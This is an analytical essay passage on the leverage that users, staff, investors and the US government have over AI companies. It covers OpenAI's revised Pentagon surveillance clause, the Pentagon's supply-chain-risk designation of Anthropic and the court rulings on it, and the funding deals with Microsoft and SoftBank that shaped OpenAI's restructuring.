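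On 2 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced new wording for the company's Pentagon contract. The models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and the Pentagon understands this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought commercially. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the models without a further agreement. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman had approached the Pentagon to rework the contract, and the two sides had agreed on the language but not yet signed it.

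The clause on bought data was an improvement on paper, but it is hard to say how much it restrains the Pentagon in practice because neither side has released the full contract. OpenAI told Kahn that government rules prevented it from releasing the contract. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". American intelligence agencies have long held that they may lawfully collect Americans' data "incidentally" while watching foreigners, and the new wording might permit this too. The article also questions whether the promise about the NSA is in the contract. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe it was, though he co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds.

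The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) noted that OpenAI announced no change on autonomous weapons. OpenAI says its models could not power such weapons because it provides them only through the cloud, not on the weapons themselves, and runs its own safety checks. It also reads the contract as locking in today's law and policy, even if the government later changes them. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI disagreed about the policy, writing on X that the Pentagon can change its own rules whenever it wants.

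QuitGPT had asked for refusals that somebody could verify. It got half a refusal, on surveillance, in a contract that outsiders cannot read.

### Users, staff, press and rivals

OpenAI announced the agreement on a Friday and the new wording the following Monday. Most people who canceled a monthly plan that Saturday had already paid for the month, so OpenAI had lost almost no revenue by Monday. If users influenced the decision to change the wording, they did so through what OpenAI's managers could see that weekend and what they feared would come next. Claude was at the top of Apple's chart of free apps, protesters had covered the pavement outside OpenAI's offices with chalk, and Altman was answering questions from the public on X.

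Employees had begun pressing earlier, and many had signed an open letter the week before supporting Anthropic's refusal. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly dismissed the contract's extra safeguards as "window dressing". Kahn thought some of the executives' posts were meant to calm their own staff, and Altman first admitted in an internal message that the company "shouldn't have rushed". Researchers are much harder to replace than subscribers, and Anthropic was an obvious place for unhappy ones to go.

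The wording of OpenAI's new clause suggests that the detailed criticism mattered. The clause covers commercially bought data, which lawyers, journalists and other critics had concentrated on. OpenAI offered nothing new on "killer robots", though QuitGPT had complained about them as loudly as about surveillance. A company worried mainly about cancellations would have had good reason to address both. However, the Pentagon may have been more willing to give way on surveillance, in which case the wording is weaker evidence of whose criticism influenced OpenAI.

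Anthropic played an indirect but important part, because its refusal gave the public something to compare OpenAI's agreement with. The Atlantic had reported that purchased data was one of the main obstacles in Anthropic's talks. OpenAI was claiming stronger safeguards than Anthropic had ever had, which was hard to defend while OpenAI's contract left the question of purchased data open.

The change also required little of OpenAI or the Pentagon. OpenAI kept the contract, and the Pentagon gave up something it said it had never wanted to do. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Under the rule for threats set out earlier, a small expected loss is enough when the target gives up almost nothing by complying. I would give most of the credit for the change to staff and to the critics whose objections the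 press reported, with users adding urgency. The episode is poor evidence that subscribers could win a concession that OpenAI or the Pentagon badly wanted to refuse.

### Whether advertising weakens subscribers

Advertising has so far hardly reduced OpenAI's dependence on subscribers. Its $1 billion run rate in August was at most 2.5% of the company's total, which had already reached $40 billion in July. That is about $1 a year for each of OpenAI's roughly one billion weekly users, compared with $240 a year from a Plus subscriber.

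Advertising slightly increases free users' influence over OpenAI. When they leave, the company still saves the cost of answering their questions, but it now also loses a little revenue. Advertising weakens the effect of subscribers canceling in protest if they keep using the free version, because OpenAI can earn something by showing them ads. As advertising grows, it therefore becomes more important for boycott organizers to persuade people to stop using ChatGPT altogether, which demands more of them than canceling a payment.

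Individual advertisers don't have much power either. OpenAI initially required them to spend at least $200,000 on a trial, but it has since dropped the minimum and now has tens of thousands of advertisers. Even if it had only 20,000, they would spend an average of $50,000 a year each. According to Sacra, OpenAI signed up two advertising intermediaries in November to help fill unsold space. OpenAI therefore wants more advertisers than it has, which gives them some influence as a group.

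Advertisers could press OpenAI for safer surroundings for their brands. OpenAI already keeps advertisements away from conversations about health and politics, and does not show them to users it believes are under 18. But advertisers also gain from longer conversations and more personal data, which may not be good for users. OpenAI promises that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see private conversations. It also plans to let businesses interact with people in "more native ways" inside ChatGPT, which could make an advertisement harder to tell from an answer. OpenAI has a reason to allow this even if no advertiser threatens to leave, because it earns more from the kinds of advertisements that sell best.

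## The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The US government pays AI companies much less than businesses and consumers do. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had an agreement of the same length and maximum value, and Google and xAI also agreed that year to develop military prototypes. The maximum averages $100 million a year, which was about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and about 0.3% of its revenue in the twelve months through September 2026. It was about 0.4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026.

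In March 2026 Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told a court that the company's annual rate of sales to public bodies had quadrupled between December and January, and that it expected more than $500 million a year from them in 2026. This account comes from Reuters' summary of his declaration, published in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of Claude, and Anthropic refused. In response, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic at all.

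### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, where it was available through Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which builds data systems for the military.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the facts neither side disputed. National security agencies had their own version of Claude, called Claude Gov, with looser rules than the commercial one. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons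 attack targets without human intervention.

Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks for the Pentagon, in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law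 would not have protected people from them.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy, and Hegseth would have found it awkward to grant one to a company that was publicly criticising the policy.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

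Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. Then he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from government systems and from contractors' work on them. He also threatened to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from everybody affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the two limits. The judge in the case later pointed out that using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a threat.

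Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a public statement, Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had up to six months to stop. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

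Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, blocked Claude that day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, and Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never signed a contract. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

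### The Pentagon's case

Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and voters can remove the government that commands it. If each supplier could forbid lawful operations it disliked, the military's powers would depend partly on which company had won the contract. This objection holds even if the supplier is right about a particular use, because somebody still has to decide, and the Pentagon answers to the public in a way that Anthropic, which nobody elected, doesn't.

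The Pentagon also worried about whether it could rely on Anthropic's software. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. News reports in the court record described a conversation with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. But Michael wrote that the episode made officials doubt whether the software would keep working when they needed it.

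Thayer (2026) makes the most reasonable version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. He objects to a company supplying something the military cannot do without while keeping control over its lawful uses, because this leaves commanders uncertain about what they can rely on.

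All this is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company. Nobody in the dispute denied that it could, including Anthropic and the judge who ruled against the government. But Hegseth's post also barred aircraft manufacturers from using Claude in their payroll offices, and the same facts are a much weaker reason for that.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic sued on 9 March, claiming mainly that the government had punished it for its speech. The First Amendment protects public criticism of the government and bars the government from using its contracts to retaliate for it. Under the test the district court applied, Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken them anyway.

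Anthropic's best evidence was what the officials themselves had said. Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", though it is hard to see how giving interviews would make software more likely to fail.

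The government's conduct also suggested that it did not fear sabotage. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance, and the two limits were in force throughout. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties on social media before officials had written the required findings. In April, after the designation, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. The National Security Agency was already deploying it, according to press reports at the time.

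The government also failed to defend its technical argument. Michael had warned that Anthropic might use back doors to disable Claude during a war. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military is running it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

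On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the president's order, Hegseth's post and the designation were unlawful retaliation, and that the government should have given Anthropic a hearing first. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order the government's contractors to shun Anthropic, which she called a secondary boycott.

The timing and terms of Hegseth's threat count against the claim of retaliation. He threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it conditional on Anthropic refusing the contract term. If speech had been the only problem, accepting the term would not have helped. Lin answered that Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview on the subject, and that Hegseth raised the designation only after the dispute had reached the press. She also cited a government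 filing that described Anthropic as a risk whatever its contract allowed, and took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have prevented the designation. That is a lot to infer from a sentence a lawyer wrote months later. Most likely, Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted to stop buying Claude, and anger at the publicity helps explain why the government tried to stop so many others from buying it.

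### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority over cases under the second. Anthropic therefore had to challenge the designation in two courts at once.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | a Senate proposal of 2010 | 2018 |
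| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a system |
| Court | district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 |

The appeal, No. 26-1049, depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word, like "sabotage", implies bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed, writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He reasoned that to manipulate something can simply mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can simply mean to withhold it. On that reading, Anthropic met the definition because it controls how Claude behaves and wanted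 to withhold Claude from two uses.

He also answered the point about back doors. Anthropic may be unable to change a model that the military already has, he argued, but it trains the next one, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it, and can reject one they dislike. The concern also applies to every AI company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, and that is equally true of the models that were replacing Claude.

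On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for that advocacy. Katsas also excused the lack of advance notice because, in the majority's view, an earlier chance to object would have changed nothing. Anthropic had received the supporting documents on 19 March and responded to them, and Hegseth had refused in June to reconsider.

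Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had deceived nobody, since it had stated its limits openly and written them into a contract. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also recognized that, under the ruling, Anthropic's successor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

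Her warning about the successor is the part of the case that matters most to other AI companies. Until 2026, a supplier that refused the Pentagon's terms could expect to lose the contract. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that is able and willing to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable could also be shut out of other contractors' defence work. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes the same complaint on behalf of technology companies in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

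The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older and narrower law. Lin also ruled on the president's order and Hegseth's post, which went much further than the exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld. The courts do disagree about motive, and only a higher court can settle that.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later 17 former officials from administrations of both parties backed the request, among them former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They argued that no other court can revisit the decision, so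 it will govern how the Pentagon treats every contractor. They also faulted the Pentagon for never explaining why it needed mass domestic surveillance or how it could lawfully conduct such surveillance, which its references to "lawful uses" had left unclear.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion was still in force when he wrote on 20 November.

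### Forecasts and revenue

To win an early court order, Anthropic had to show that the measures would do it serious and lasting harm, so in March its executives gave sworn estimates of the loss. The table compares these estimates with Anthropic's annualized revenue of $18.8 billion, which is four times its revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

| What Anthropic might lose | March estimate | Share of $18.8 billion |
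| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | more than $150 million a year | about 0.8% |
| All expected public-sector sales | more than $500 million a year | about 2.7% |
| Sales across the whole business in 2026 | "multiple billions" | at least 11%, if "multiple" means two or more |

The estimates overlap, so they should not be added. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, reached the largest estimate by accounting for how likely each customer was to interpret the ban as broadly as possible. He also expected investors to lose confidence, which would raise the cost of new capital.

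Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said a partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had switched to a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, and Anthropic lost more than $100 million in expected sales. He said talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million had also run into trouble. One customer had paused a $15 million contract, and a financial-technology firm had cut another from $10 million to $5 million, blaming the situation with the Pentagon. Most of this money was in deals Anthropic hoped to make, while the pause and the cut together accounted for $20 million.

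Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Demand for Claude was growing so fast that it would have hidden even a large loss, so these totals don't reveal how much the designation cost or whether the executives exaggerated. The executives did have a reason to choose high estimates, since they were asking a court for help.

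Anthropic's revenue grew so fast that nobody could have told from its accounts whether the designation had cost it a hypothetical $3 billion in sales between January and September. Revenue in those months was about $33 billion, roughly thirteen times the $2.5 billion or so from the same months of 2025. With another $3 billion, it would have been about fourteen times as high.

The courts also prevented much of what the executives had forecast. The forecasts had assumed that all the measures would stay in force, but Lin blocked the ones before her on 26 March, four weeks after Trump and Hegseth announced them. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other law, describing what Anthropic faced as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic could then sell to civilian agencies but not for Pentagon contracts.

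Government lawyers narrowed the ban further in Lin's court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an article by the law firm Wiley, they said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said the designation under the older law would not stop contractors from using Claude as a general tool to write software for a national security system. These limits were much narrower than Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, so a customer whose lawyers followed the case had less reason to leave.

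Anthropic probably also replaced some of the lost sales. It was so short of computing capacity that year that it limited customers' use, so it could have given a departing customer's share to someone else. Its refusal also attracted new users. A better estimate would come from comparing how spending on Claude changed after 27 February among defence contractors and among similar firms with no military business. Anthropic could do this from its billing records.

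### The buyer and the state

As a customer, the Pentagon had little leverage over Anthropic. If it had simply stopped buying, Anthropic by its own estimate would have lost about $150 million a year. Accepting the demand would have meant giving up limits that the company described as part of its founding purpose, and some staff might have left. Refusing was the sensible choice under the rule for threats set out earlier.

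The government's threat put much more revenue at risk than the Pentagon contracts. Assuming "multiple billions" means $2 billion, the forecast loss across Anthropic's whole business was 13 times the loss of those contracts. Most of the lost revenue would have come from other buyers, who had no complaint about Anthropic's limits but feared what the government might do to them.

Such fear can spread easily because a customer gives up so little by dropping Anthropic. Imagine a manufacturer that earns $1 billion a year from the Pentagon and pays Anthropic $5 million. If its lawyers see even a 2% chance that using Claude would lose it the military work, the expected loss is $20 million, four times its Claude bill, so it may drop Claude without being ordered to. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. After the September ruling, lawyers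 at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The government had told a court that the law did not require contractors to do so.

An ordinary customer cannot do the same. If a bank stopped using Claude over a contract term, other banks would not expect it to punish them for continuing to use it. A government can also cancel licences, open investigations and bring prosecutions, and Trump's post alluded to some of these powers. Its influence over an AI company therefore depends little on how much it spends there.

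Anthropic refused to give in to either threat, and money alone doesn't explain why. Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that he would cut Anthropic off from everybody affiliated with the Pentagon, so its managers knew they were risking more than one contract. They may have expected the courts to protect them, as Judge Lin partly did. They may also have underestimated the danger, since the estimate of "multiple billions" came after they refused. But the simplest reading is that they meant what they said about the two limits and risked a large loss to keep them.

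The government's need for Claude gave Anthropic some protection. The Pentagon could not remove it overnight, which is why both Trump and Hegseth allowed six months. The Pentagon used that time to reduce its dependence, and Michael told reporters that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model from any company. If the Pentagon can switch between several suppliers, it will find it easier to carry out its next threat against any of them.

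### What the rivals accepted

Hegseth was confident that he had other suppliers, and he turned out to be right within hours. OpenAI announced the agreement described in the last section on the evening of 27 February. Fortune noted that OpenAI had publicly backed Anthropic's stand hours earlier. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", with clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Sam Altman said the agreement reflected OpenAI's bans on domestic mass surveillance and on using force without human responsibility, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). These sound like the limits the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for demanding. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's clauses mostly restated existing law and policy, so the Pentagon gave up little by agreeing, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold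 even if the law allowed more. Amodei took roughly this view in a memo to his staff, dismissing OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". Another explanation is that the Pentagon was by then more willing to compromise with a company that had not embarrassed it.

The Pentagon had also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", an issue that had hardly come up in its dispute with Anthropic. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) revealed the contract document containing this request in September. A refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. AI companies train their models to decline some harmful requests, which gives some protection even when nobody checks whether the user is following the contract. If a military model rarely refused, protection would depend more on contract terms, which an AI company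 cannot easily enforce on a classified network.

OpenAI denied agreeing to this. Its spokesman Nate Evans said that the document seemed to be an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement did not contain it.

The evidence is mixed on whether the text with the phrase was the signed contract. The Intercept obtained the text, contract version P00003, through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026), which retold The Intercept's report, the request asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents released was marked as a draft. In another document, which both sides signed on 6 February, OpenAI agrees to version P00003. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text with the phrase was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the government withdrew the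 confirmation and said it needed more time to investigate.

A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, then said that the phrase does not appear in any current contract with OpenAI, which does not rule out an earlier one. OpenAI's denial is broader, and it could be correct if the government had filed the wrong text under the right number. Whatever OpenAI signed, the Pentagon's request is well established. It came more than two weeks before the ultimatum to Anthropic, when OpenAI was under no public threat.

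Less is known about what the other suppliers accepted. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In 2018 Google had pulled out of Project Maven, a military programme for analysing drone footage, after its staff protested. In September Michael said that soldiers using Maven's successor preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

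Hegseth's January policy required every new AI contract to include the term "any lawful use", so Google and xAI have presumably accepted that term too. Their classified agreements may contain further conditions, or exceptions like the ones OpenAI announced. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the agreements.

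## Microsoft, SoftBank and the restructuring of OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity and is now a company in which employees and outside investors hold about three quarters of the shares. Its funders pressed for much of this change, and some made their money conditional on it. They got ordinary shares and the possibility of higher returns. But largely because of two state attorneys general, who had no money in OpenAI, the nonprofit kept formal control of the company.

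### Musk's donations and the for-profit arm

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk gave it about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent until September 2020. Neither side disputed these facts in Musk's lawsuit, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), a January 2026 ruling in the case.

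In 2017 the founders came to think that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, would take more money than donors would give. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever leaned towards adding a for-profit company. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, as its "cash cow". On 20 September he lost patience and told the others either to start something of their own or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would give nothing more until they committed themselves.

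Making the funding conditional seemed to work at first. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Brockman also sent reassurances. But in November Brockman wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) Musk had asked for a promise about the others' intentions, which he had no way to check.

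Musk left the board in February 2018. He had already stopped the quarterly payments but kept paying the rent. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, whose investors' returns were capped. OpenAI moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property to the subsidiary. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion.

OpenAI would probably have turned to commercial money even if Musk had kept donating at the same rate. He had been giving $20 million a year, and Microsoft's first investment was worth fifty years of those donations. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft and other backers were unwilling to donate billions and wanted a financial return, which a charity could not give them.

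Musk may not have opposed a for-profit company either. Sutskever testified in 2026 that Musk accepted the idea but insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the other founders refused him control. But the court order also records Musk insisting in 2017 that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". His departure probably had more effect on who would be in charge when OpenAI took commercial money than on whether it would take it.

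It also left Musk without a say. Altman sent him a draft of the terms for OpenAI LP in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. When Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard in March 2018 that OpenAI was planning a commercial venture, he wondered in an email whether the big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that its staff could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back".

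### What Microsoft bought

Microsoft made three large investments in OpenAI's for-profit arm, then invested another $750 million in late 2024. The court order gives the terms.

| Date | Investment | Most it could earn back | Multiple | Other rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | exclusive supplier of cloud computing; exclusive licence to sell one model for a year |
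| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | wider rights to sell products based on OpenAI's technology |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 | wider intellectual property rights |

The multiple fell because OpenAI had become a safer bet. Microsoft accepted a smaller potential return on each dollar and took more rights over the technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. By the time of the trial, Microsoft could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected sales of the technology. Nadella put Microsoft's total revenue from the relationship at about $9.5 billion before costs, nearly three quarters of what it had invested, according to Quartz (2026).

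These were strong rights for a commercial partner, but the early agreements gave Microsoft no claim on any technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, a limit Microsoft later removed. None of the rights that Nadella described let Microsoft choose OpenAI's directors or its chief executive. The nonprofit's board made those decisions, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

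### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In autumn 2023 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a report on Altman at the request of other directors. He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment not conducive to developing AGI safely. On Friday 17 November the directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, and Brockman left with him.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but heard nothing before the board fired Sam Altman. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testified that a director should have contacted Microsoft, as OpenAI's largest investor, and called the board's conduct "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He asked the directors why they had fired Altman and got no clear answer.

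Microsoft could not reverse the vote, but its contracts protected its own products, because it held a licence to the models and already ran them on its own computers. It could also hire OpenAI's staff. Within 24 hours, according to The American Bazaar, it had completed the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues. It then offered a job to every OpenAI employee. Nadella told the court he had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

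Hundreds of employees said they would go to Microsoft. Five days after the dismissal, the board, including Sutskever, voted to bring Altman back. Sutskever said he had feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and called his change of mind "a Hail Mary". Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman resigned.

The employees also had money at stake. Press reports described a pending sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that would let staff sell some of their shares at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. A buyer was unlikely to pay that for a company that had lost its chief executive and was about to lose its researchers, so the staff had a strong financial reason to want Altman back quickly. The sale also gave them a reason to stay, because an employee who went to Microsoft might never sell those shares. Since leaving would be expensive for the staff, the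 directors might have doubted their threat to leave.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign much more credible. An employee who resigned would have a job, colleagues and computers to train models on by the following week. Without the offer, staff could still have joined rival laboratories or waited for Altman to found a company, but that would have taken longer and they might not have been able to stay together.

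Still, the employees had more influence than Microsoft did. If Altman and Brockman alone had accepted Microsoft's offer, the board would have kept a working company and could have looked for a new chief executive. It gave way because it risked losing nearly everyone who could build the models. Money affected the outcome mainly through the employees' shares. Microsoft's $13 billion gave it a reason to act, but neither Nadella's reported testimony nor the court order describes a threat to withhold funding.

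Microsoft then used its position to ask for a say. On 20 November, with Altman still out, Nadella said that OpenAI's governance would have to change because "surprises are bad". Nadella left open whether Microsoft wanted its own directors (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). In texts shown to the jury in 2026, he and Altman discussed who should join the new board. Microsoft had no contractual right to choose the directors, but it was hard to ignore because it had just offered to employ OpenAI's entire staff.

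### Funding that depended on a new structure

OpenAI's managers had wanted to change its structure well before investors made it a condition. In February 2022 Altman sent Microsoft plans for a reorganisation whose stated aims included removing the nonprofit from formal control.

OpenAI began raising much larger sums in 2024, and these came with conditions. In October it raised $6.6 billion from investors who, according to press reports, could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a conventional for-profit company within two years. A refund clause like this gives investors more leverage than a threat not to invest again, because OpenAI would have had to repay money it had probably already spent.

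SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed on 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI in two payments, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. It planned for other investors to provide up to $10 billion of the total. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives these terms and the condition SoftBank set.

| SoftBank's 2025 agreement | If OpenAI restructured in time | If it did not |
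| --- | --- | --- |
| First payment, April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second payment, December 2025 | up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | up to $40 billion | $20 billion |

The deadline was the end of 2025, or early 2026 in certain circumstances, and missing it would have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion. OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount*. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports from audited accounts that the company spent $34 billion in 2025. The $20 billion would have covered almost all of the difference between that year's revenue and spending.

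The rule for threats in the first section predicts that OpenAI would comply, because it stood to lose a great deal and its managers already wanted the change. SoftBank's threat mainly set a date for it. Because the managers wanted the change anyway, the episode is weak evidence of whether SoftBank could have made them do something they disliked.

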